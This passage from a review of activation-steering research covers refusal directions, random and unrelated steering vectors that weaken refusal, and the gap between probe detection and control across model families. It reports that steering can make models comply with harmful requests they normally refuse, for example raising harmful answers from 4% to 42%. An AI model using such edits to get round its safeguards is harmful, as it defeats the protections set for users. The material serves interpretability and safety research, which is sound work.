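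The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the midline between the two. This follows from the cosine similarity, so it is not further evidence that the directions are similar. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the share along the midline is cos(θ/2), which is about 0.94 when cos θ is 0.75.

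A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The same gap appeared in the newer Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Signals specific to each type of refusal became distinct mainly in the last layers. The researchers interpret these results to mean that models first commit to refusing and later specify the reason.

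Steering supports part of this account. Adding either direction generally made the tuned models refuse answerable questions. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. In example replies, adding only the knowledge-specific part led to mentions of uncertainty, while adding only the safety-specific part led to mentions of rules and risk. There are too few examples to establish how reliably this happens.

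Son and colleagues say that tests with random vectors of length 1 confirmed that the rise in refusals was specific to the chosen directions. They give no refusal rates for those vectors, so readers can't tell how much more the chosen directions raised refusals. The omission matters most for Gemma, where the effect was small. In a separate control, disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific signal reduced it more than disabling random heads did. This supports a link between those heads and the internal signal, but it does not show that they change what the model says.

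### Random directions also weaken refusal

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) greatly strengthened the case for such controls by showing that steering with random vectors made Llama, Qwen and Falcon models answer some harmful requests that they normally refused. In the first version of the study, harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The revised version, presented at ICLR 2026, gives a range of 1% to 13%. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so these figures exclude them.

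Features from a sparse autoencoder also raised compliance, even when they represented innocuous concepts such as "brand identity". In the paper's first version, the increase was 2 to 4 percentage points larger than with random vectors, but the revised abstract describes the two as "comparable". Without the random vectors for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the model links brand identity to refusal. A feature that weakened refusal on one prompt usually failed to do so on others, unlike the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which works on most prompts.

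The random vectors are unlikely to have opposed the refusal direction by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. But the added vectors were 0.75 to 2 times as long as an average activation, and transformer layers rescale the residual stream before processing it. If a perpendicular vector twice as long as the activation is added, the sum is √5 times as long as the activation, and rescaling shrinks the activation's original contents, including the refusal signal, to about 45% of their strength. This could explain part of the effect even if the random directions have no meaning.

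Ordinary steering vectors can have the same side effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards unrelated traits weakened refusal across six models from three families. In one Qwen model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that removing a single component from a steering vector restored most of the lost safety and kept the intended effect. Much of the harm from those vectors therefore seems to come from one component, so generic disruption is probably not the full explanation.

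A change in behaviour is weak evidence about a steering direction until researchers know what other vectors of the same length would do. Suppose steering towards politeness raises harmful compliance from 0% to 10%. If random vectors of the same length produce 8% compliance on average, and a quarter of them reach 10%, the experiment provides almost no evidence about politeness in particular. Researchers need the full distribution of results from random vectors because individual vectors vary so much.

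The right control also depends on the intervention. Steering in a random direction tends to lower refusal, so the effect of random steering is a serious rival explanation when steering makes a model comply, but a much less obvious one when it makes a model refuse a harmless question about yoga. For ablation, a random direction is too weak a control. The component it removes is only about 1/64 as long as a 4,096-dimensional activation, so removing almost any meaningful direction should have a larger effect. A direction extracted in the same way from different data is a tougher control, and Ivanova's results include two. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, close to the normal 4.9%, but removing the Tajik one raised it to 33%. A direction extracted from harmful and harmless prompts therefore may not have the full effect, though even a poor one can have some.

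### Which claim survives

The evidence supports the claim that researchers can control refusal in the open chat models tested, using a modest set of contrasting prompts to find a direction that strongly raises or lowers it. Generic disruption is an unlikely explanation because the effect is large, consistent across prompts and works both ways, although random baselines for all 13 original models would test this better. Whether the same holds in other architectures is a separate question, since all 13 models are transformers, and so is whether a direction found in one model works in another.

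"Mediated by a single direction" is best read as saying that one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses. The evidence does not support the stronger idea that refusal consists of one direction. Other directions also control refusal, a system prompt can produce it after the main direction is removed, and the judgement of harm that normally precedes refusal is at least partly separate from it.

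## Experiments in which a concept can be read but not steered

Researchers can use the same direction to detect refusal and to change it. For other concepts, they have built nearly perfect probes and then found that steering along the same direction does little or even backfires. A probe that detects lies may therefore offer no way to prevent them.

A probe can read a concept from a model's activations even when later layers don't respond to the direction the probe uses, in which case steering along that direction has no effect. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and its later layers respond only to the first coordinate. Questions about real places give the activations (2, 1) and (4, 1), and questions about invented places give (2, 5) and (4, 5). A probe on the second coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The difference in means is (0, 4), so adding any multiple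 of it changes only the second coordinate and leaves the output the same.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe that exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

### Output format and invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares two behaviours in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. The first is output format. When a user asks for JSON, a common data format, the model always wraps it in code fences, the markers that set off a block of code.

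The researchers computed their format direction from the model's output weights by subtracting the weights for the fence token from those for the opening brace that starts plain JSON. The model has a list of weights for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of that list with the final activation. Adding a token's weights to the activation therefore raises that token's score.

The resulting direction separated fenced from unfenced replies. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 also removed the fences from every test reply, though the edit was only 0.6% as long as the activation. None of 100 random directions of equal length did this, nor did any of ten directions built from irrelevant token pairs.

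The second behaviour was answering questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Gemma made up an answer about 70% of the time. A probe trained on 50 invented and 50 real entities reached an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The difference in means also separated the two sets perfectly, but steering with it made Gemma refuse less often and make up more answers.

Galeone and colleagues built another detection direction from the output weights by subtracting confident opening words such as "The" from cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". It also separated the sets almost perfectly. Steering with it cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing refusals of real questions, so it partly controlled the behaviour. They built a refusal direction in the same way from words such as "cannot" and "Yes".

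The word-based detection direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, at an angle of about 83 degrees. Their cosine similarity was 0.12, compared with a typical 0.02 for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The difference in means had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

The word-based cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Galeone and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that their choice of words did not produce the result. But they used the same word lists in every model, and the lists overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" appears on opposite sides. The detection direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction four. If the words' weights were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the overlaps alone would give

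cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The small positive value may therefore reflect the word lists more than the models. The −0.06 is better evidence that detecting a concept does not imply being able to control it, because that detector came from activations.

### A partial repair, and what the cosine does not predict

The researchers then rotated the word-based detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal:

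v = cos(15°) × detection + sin(15°) × (the part of refusal perpendicular to detection)

Rotating the direction raised its cosine with refusal from 0.12 to about 0.37. Steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on questions with subtler inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

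These figures compare steering with no steering, so they don't show that the rotation helped. Galeone and colleagues report no results for the unrotated directions on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced refusal rates of 80% to 90%, and the differences were within the noise.

Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that the cosine between a detector and the direction that controls a behaviour predicts whether the detector can steer that behaviour. Format had seemed perfectly aligned only because they had compared one vector with itself. A format detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls format, much as with invented entities. There is also no single detection direction to measure, since the two good detectors for invented entities had a cosine of only 0.11 with each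 other. Llama, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every invented entity without steering, while Gemma usually made something up.

The two behaviours did differ in how well the steering direction detected them, with an AUROC of about 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented entities. This AUROC might be a more useful test than the cosine, but two behaviours are too few to establish that.

### Empathy directions

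Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, studied two aspects of empathy in written replies, "recognition" (showing an understanding of someone's experience) and "resonance" (responding with warmth). For each aspect, Jisun computed a difference-in-means direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 100 counselling exchanges rated high and 100 rated low. All six directions separated new high and low examples, even after a correction for surface wording.

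A classifier then scored the warmth of the steered replies from 0 to 2. Adding the resonance direction raised the score by 0.29 in Qwen, about 26% of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The rise was 8% of the gap in Llama and 4% in Gemma. In Qwen and Llama, it was larger than the rise from any of 12 random directions of equal length at the same layer, and adding the recognition direction did not raise the score. The resonance direction therefore gives weak but fairly specific control over warmth in those two models.

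The direction may control the classifier's score more than anything a reader would notice, because both the direction and the classifier came from the same labels. Six human raters performed close to chance on a calibration test, so their ratings couldn't show whether this was the case.

Steering along the recognition direction changed the text considerably but left the recognition score flat in all three models. Jisun tested the classifier before deciding whether this was a null result. The classifier separated replies to emotional and neutral prompts by 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations on warmth, but on recognition it separated them by less than 0.7 in Llama and Gemma and not at all in Qwen. It also could not reliably tell apart the replies in 16 pairs that were equally warm but differed in how much understanding they showed. Jisun therefore calls the effect of recognition steering "unmeasurable"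 rather than absent.

Gemma was a partial exception, because ablating the recognition direction at every layer lowered the classifier's recognition score from 0.31 to 0.11. This drop was about as large as the gap between emotional and neutral prompts without intervention. Ablation also shortened the replies, but that did not fully explain the drop. Gemma may need this direction to express recognition even though adding more of it has no measurable effect.

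### The realization effect in risky choices

People tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have realised, for example by selling shares. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether a language model represents the difference between paper and realised losses and uses it when making risky choices.

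One experiment used 756 matched pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing an open outcome and the other a closed one. The difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B gave a direction. In 756 new pairs, the closed-outcome prompt scored higher along this direction 91% of the time. In 324 pairs that also included a request for a bet or an investment choice, it scored higher 81% of the time.

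Steering had almost no effect on those choices. Walsh and Barkett tried five strengths, from −50 to +150, on 648 prompts. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, but the median change was zero at every strength. The average rose even at −50, although steering in the opposite direction should have lowered it.

Without steering, the researchers could easily have misinterpreted the activations. Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along the direction drew bets 84 francs larger. Once the researchers accounted for topic, amounts and other features of the prompts, the difference shrank to 5 francs, which was not statistically significant.

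As a positive control, the model labelled each situation "paper" or "realized". Steering should change these labels if it changes the concept at all. The share labelled "realized" moved from 14.0% to 19.8% at strength +100 and to 12.0% at −100. Both shifts had the expected sign but were small, and overall accuracy stayed near 50%. The test also used a slightly different steering direction, and some prompts contained the instruction twice.

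The null result has two plausible explanations. Gemma may not use the distinction when it bets, which Walsh and Barkett think is more likely, or the edit may barely have changed what the model represents. They argue that even an edit that was too weak would have had an effect that reversed when the edit's sign was flipped. But that reversal would be detectable only if the effect was large enough to stand out from the noise.

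### Why a readable direction may have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain the gap by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. For a direction v, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is approximately

σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × corrₚ(r, Jv)

As before, Jv is the change the push causes in each token's output score. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. σₚ and corrₚ are the standard deviation and correlation across tokens, weighted by each token's current probability.

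The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the push affects the output. The second, responsiveness, depends on the context. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens. Responsiveness is 0.5 when q is 50% and 0.01 when q is 0.01%, so the same push has a fiftieth of the effect in the second case. The third factor, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others, and it can be negative.

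Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models from different families. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept.

Probes make poor controls partly because the output in a typical context was sensitive mainly to 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the model's width. Ordinary probe training doesn't favour these directions over others that separate the examples equally well. Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes". For each concept, they estimated the 128 directions with the largest effect on the output and restricted the probe's weights to their span.

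The restriction lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. It raised a steering score, which combines concept expression with fluency, by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with Mistral and Qwen in between. This gain is useful for anyone who wants one direction for both detection and steering. But plain difference-in-means directions often steered about as well, so the more complicated method may not be worth using for steering alone.

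Causal probes also leave the alignment problem largely unsolved. The best direction for promoting a concept varied by context, and a direction taken from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. A fixed direction is therefore likely to work poorly on some prompts.

Steering also depends on the choice of layer. Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation, and measured how often the correct answer ranked first. Across 24 concepts in each of five models, a concept's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to change "London" answers to "Paris" worked at layer 22 but not at layer 13, the middle layer that researchers often choose by default. Part of the correlation comes from concepts where both accuracy and steering are near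 zero, and without them it was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. The main tests covered only one-token answers.

### Whether steering reproduces a natural change

A steering vector can change behaviour without recreating anything the model does by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* using function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task. The tasks were converting present tense to past in a Qwen model and translating English to Spanish in a Llama model.

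Each test question had two versions. One followed ten correct examples of the task, and the other followed the same examples with their answers shuffled. The difference between the two activations is the natural change, the one that the correct examples cause. For a reference effect, Shih and colleagues copied the correct activations into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one. They then compared smaller edits with it on 64 new prompts per model:

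| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the correct activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steer at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steer at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Other directions of equal length had little or no positive effect in Llama, so the effect was specific to the direction of its steering vector. But in Qwen, three other structured directions worked slightly better than the intended one. The results come from single tasks that the researchers chose because steering worked well on them, but they show that steering can succeed without restoring the activation the model would naturally have.

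In the first row of the table, even the correct activation did almost nothing when copied in at one layer, presumably because the model also relies on information elsewhere. So if a natural-sized edit at one layer fails, the model may still use the concept.

Small local edits can steer a model when it relies on the information at the point being edited. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen model to write out each step of two puzzles, then changed its internal record of one step without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered record 80% of the time in one puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

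### What a null result needs

A failed steering experiment means little until researchers show that the same procedure could have succeeded. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) report that a direction against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) failed their strict statistical test in Qwen3-14B. The test might have been too strict for any direction to pass, but a direction that switches English to French then passed the same kind of test in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model. This makes the earlier failure informative, but they still don't treat it as evidence that the effect is absent, because they had not measured how often one part of the test would miss a real effect.

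In *Interpretability without actionability*, a study of medical triage, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed 20 sparse autoencoder features linked to medical hazards in Qwen 2.5 7B. The edit corrected none of 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of 65 correct detections. Changing random features had no effect either. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but without a control showing that the edit took effect, the same result could mean that it didn't. Even if it did, zero corrections in 79 cases is compatible with a true correction rate of up to 4.6%.

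The same study shows why steering needs to be tested at several strengths. A probe detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's replies flagged only 45% of them, or 73% with a better method of reading the replies. Steering at a strength of 1 corrected five missed hazards and disrupted five correct detections, no better than a random direction. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 and disrupted four. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time to test a random direction at 10, but at 5 a random direction disrupted more detections than it corrected. If they had stopped at 1, they would have reported a null result. By contrast, *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes behaviour that rose steadily with strength but levelled off far below a target set in advance, so weak steering is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

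The edit must also be able to produce the behaviour that researchers measure. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models along directions associated with false answers to trivia questions, but corrected no answers at any of six strengths. A truthfulness direction can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and the two smallest models answered only 10% to 13% of the questions correctly without steering. Getting the model to admit that it doesn't know would have been a fairer test. Roy and colleagues also steered at one layer and one token position, using probes with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73.

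A concept can control behaviour even if steering with one direction for it has no effect. Galeone and colleagues amplified a sparse autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times without changing how often Gemma 2 2B refused. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found another such feature for the same model. Adding it at the end of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question made the chat model refuse almost every question about players, films, cities and songs. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The vector they added was about twice as long as the activation, so it may not reproduce a natural change. The experiment still shows that a direction for recognising unknown names can control refusal in this model, although the directions that Galeone and colleagues tried mostly could not.

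## Repeating one method on many model families

Arditi and colleagues repeated their refusal procedure on 13 chat models, and it worked on all of them. Other steering methods have had much more mixed results. Some of their failures reflect real differences between models, but others come from a poorly chosen layer or steering strength. Scoring errors can also make a method look better than it is.

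### Three methods on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) reran three published methods on up to 36 transformers with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tried these methods on only a few models. The team counts 14 families, but they count successive releases such as Llama 1 and Llama 2 separately, so there are fewer independent lineages.

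The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. Its premise is that a model's preference for the correct answer builds up gradually over the later layers. DoLa uses the logit lens to read an earlier layer's prediction, and scores each token by how much its probability has grown since then:

score = log(final probability / early probability)

Suppose the probability of a false answer grows from 20% to 30% and that of the true answer from 5% to 25%. The unmodified model ranks the false answer higher, but DoLa selects the true one because its probability grew fivefold.

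DoLa's developers had reported results only for Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, accuracy at choosing the single correct answer rose from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy did not rise in any of the other eight models, and it fell by 2 to 5 points in three of them.

Part of DoLa's originally reported gain came from a scoring error. Its developers had treated raw scores as log-probabilities, which can favour an answer because of its length. They reported that a measure of the probability given to correct answers rose from 0.41 to 0.64 in Llama 1. The correct calculation gives 0.52, which removes about half the gain.

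The premise also seems wrong for many models. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an early one therefore does little to identify the correct answer.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. After a few pairs such as "hot, cold", a model responds to a new word with its opposite. A function vector is built from selected attention heads, as in the experiment by Shih and colleagues, and researchers add it to the activations when the prompt has no examples. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with examples, and researchers use it to overwrite the activation in the new prompt.

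Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared the model's accuracy using the vector with its accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the share of combinations that reached each level.

| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
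|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Better settings more than doubled the share of model-task pairs in which a function vector recovered 90% of the five-example accuracy, so many of the failures at default settings came from poor tuning. The search was generous, since in a 32-layer model it could try 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads, and the table reports the best one. Even so, 24% of the pairs never reached half of the five-example accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than the failures at default settings that the method doesn't suit some models and tasks.

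Two more assumptions failed in some models. The first is that function vectors work because a few attention heads encode the task. In one Mistral 7B model, the vector for capital cities had no real effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. The second, which both methods share, is that the vector has an effect when applied at one or more layers. Some models had no such layer, and in the rest the best layer varied widely by model and task.

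Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the differences to design features such as depth, vocabulary size and type of attention. Post-training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse. It may therefore make little sense to call a model "steerable" without naming the method.

### Steerability as a property of the dataset

An earlier study had suggested that the model matters less than the concept. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about personality and opinions. They used difference-in-means directions and measured the model's preference as

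m = score of the option that shows the trait − score of the other option

They measured m, the gap between the two scores, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the "steerability". A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength widens the gap by 2.

The slope was negative for many individual questions, meaning that steering moved the model the wrong way. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and half have a slope of −1, the average is 1, and steering appears to have a mild effect everywhere.

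The layout of the questions explained some of this variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B was the answer that matched the trait, yet the models were still easier to steer towards A in some datasets and towards B in others. Balancing the training data does not fix this, because the bias is in how the model responds to steering.

The two models largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer. Their rank correlation was 0.77 on ordinary prompts and 0.59 when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are weak evidence for this. Both also saw the same questions in the same format, so a badly written dataset would lower both slopes.

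The finding is compatible with the failures Da Silva and colleagues observed. A rank correlation compares the order of the datasets, which can be the same in two models even if steering is far weaker in one.

### Predicting which concepts will steer

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether a dataset's activations can predict how well steering will work, using 36 datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun also compared seven styles of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which fits the earlier point that a vector's success doesn't show that it is the only direction that works.

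Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖r‖² / (spread of positive examples + spread of negative examples)

Here r is the difference in means, and the spread of a set is its variance summed over all coordinates. In the worked example with four prompts, r = (3, 4), so ‖r‖² = 25. The harmful prompts have a spread of 20 and the harmless ones a spread of 5, so the ratio is 25/25 = 1.

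The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 across all models and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 within single models. The overall correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for the dataset, although the rank correlation was then only 0.56. The relationship therefore seems to hold in all three families, at least for multiple-choice questions.

Some of the correlation may come from the length of r. A longer r raises the ratio and, unless researchers rescale the vector, also makes each unit of strength a larger intervention. Length can't explain all of the correlation, because a measure of how well the paired differences line up, which ignores length, did almost as well.

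A direction can also have a high ratio even if later layers don't use it. In the earlier example of real and invented places, the ratio is 16/2 = 8, but steering has no effect. Billa's logit-lens measure, published in April 2026, addresses this problem because it uses the model's own output step. Accuracy on this measure in Gemma-2-2B also predicted how well the same concepts would steer in Qwen2.5-7B (0.85) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.88). A researcher could therefore save compute by screening concepts on a small model. The result is also stronger evidence than Tan and colleagues had that steerability depends heavily on the concept.

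These correlations come from matched concepts, each with two possible answers, groups of equal size and consistent wording. When Billa compared tasks that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The measure can also select a very poor layer for steering. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, it selected layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

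Billa repeated part of the study on two models that are not transformers, the state-space model Mamba-1.4B and the recurrent model RWKV-1.6B. As in the transformers, correct answers became readable only late in the network. But Billa did not steer either model, so the study does not show whether the measure predicts steering in those architectures.

### One behaviour across seven models

In *Steering the Language Axis* (August 2026), Srivastav searched much more thoroughly for a single behaviour, the language of the reply. The study covers about 1.32 million replies and seven models of about 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families. At each layer, Srivastav found the main directions along which activations vary and kept the one that best separated two languages.

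Steering worked in every family. All four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters switched completely from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English at some combination of layer and strength. The direction clearly mattered, since at one setting in Qwen 3.5-2B, steering produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal length.

However, requiring success at only one of many settings is a lenient test, so the next table gives the share of all steered replies that were mostly in the target language without heavy repetition.

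| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 11.1% | 46.4% |

The two Qwen models have the highest and the lowest success rates for English to Chinese, so model family predicts success poorly here. The best layers also depended on the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. If Srivastav had used one fixed layer and strength, steering would probably have failed in several models and appeared not to generalise. Steering the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from English to Chinese was less effective, but Srivastav tested only selected layers and may have missed the best ones.

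Switching the reasoning language could also make answers worse. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, largely because some replies lacked a valid final answer. With stronger steering, the model produced Chinese every time but never gave a valid answer.

### Scoring control and its cost

That last setting would get a perfect score if only the target behaviour counted. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) therefore use two measures in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. The intervention success rate is the share of replies that mention an intended topic, such as coffee or yoga. Coherence is another model's rating of the reply's grammar, consistency and relevance. Plotting one against the other shows how much coherence a method loses as its success rate rises.

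The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Stronger edits succeeded more often, up to a plateau, but eventually reduced the text to repetition. With methods based on the logit lens, 50% to 60% of replies mentioned the target topic, and coherence stayed near normal. Edits based on probes did much worse, although the probes classified every test example correctly. In the three models that could follow instructions, asking for the topic gave a better trade-off between mentioning it and staying coherent than any edit did. For harder targets, such as religious language or French, no editing method worked consistently across models.

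Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, combine control and quality in one number. Their benchmark, AxBench, covers 500 concepts in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. A judge model rates each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for use of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. AxBench also measures detection, using the AUROC for distinguishing texts that contain the concept from texts that don't.

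| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on detection, so the detection scores are less impressive than they look. The task is probably easy because the machine-written test texts use distinctive vocabulary. Both models are versions of Gemma 2, so the ranking may not hold in other families.

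Two studies from May 2026 have already revised parts of it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute much of the sparse autoencoders' low score to wrong feature labels. They relabelled features using posts that people had tagged by topic, and steering then scored close to LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting. They tested different concepts, so the comparison with the original scores is rough.

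In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed that an instruction in the prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering applies equal strength at every token. They trained edits at every layer to imitate this variation across tokens. On AxBench, the edits scored higher than prompting in both the 2B model (0.871 versus 0.731) and the 9B model (1.120 versus 1.075), but the 2B model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the question.

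On a test of formatting instructions, however, prompting beat every steering method in two of four models and lost in the other two. AxBench may also be an unusual test because its concepts come from sparse autoencoder features, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises as often too fine-grained.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Using the same layer number in every model is usually unfair, and so is using the same relative depth. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) extends AxBench to Qwen2.5-32B and steers at layer 32 of 64, reasoning that steering usually works best at half depth. But steering at the middle layer failed in Billa's test on Gemma-2-2B and had no effect in OLMo-2-1B, where a later layer worked. Each model should instead be searched over the same range of depths, with the layer chosen on separate prompts from those in the final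 test. Tan and colleagues did this and chose layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen.

The same steering coefficient α can make a small change in one model and a large one in another, because activations and steering vectors differ in length between models. Researchers can instead compare edits by their relative size, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h is the activation before the edit and h′ is the activation after it. Srivastav used this measure to compare two kinds of direction in one model.

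Another option is to adjust the steering strength until replies are equally coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for three personality traits, and their results depended heavily on the coherence level they chose. At a coherence of 80 out of 100, difference-in-means steering scored 46 for trait expression in Llama-3.2-3B, 50 in Llama-3.1-8B and 75 in Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen looked far easier to steer. When they matched each model to the coherence of its own prompted replies, the scores were 29, 30 and 35, and most of the apparent difference between families disappeared.

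Prompts need the same wording and answer format across models, and researchers should test several layouts because models can have biases, such as favouring answer A or B. Even identical text can be split into different tokens by different models. Billa had to correct for how Mistral splits digits before comparing its results with those of the other models.

The judge and the scoring code should also be the same for every model. Even then, if the judge is noisier for one model, a difference in scores may come from the judge. The ratings from the judge that Bhalla and colleagues used correlated with human ratings at 0.94 on replies from Llama 3 8B and at 0.71 on replies from GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore need to check the judge against human ratings for each model.

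Finally, a model has to be capable of the behaviour. Da Silva and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each model with its own accuracy on five examples. They also searched layers and strengths separately for every model, and their word tasks needed no judge. Their low function-vector scores are therefore among the most convincing evidence that a steering method can work in one family and fail in another.

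## Mapping a direction from one model into another

Researchers can convert a direction from the coordinates of the model it came from (the source) into those of another (the receiver), instead of recomputing it in every model. If the converted direction still works in the receiver, they could develop a steering vector or a monitor on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

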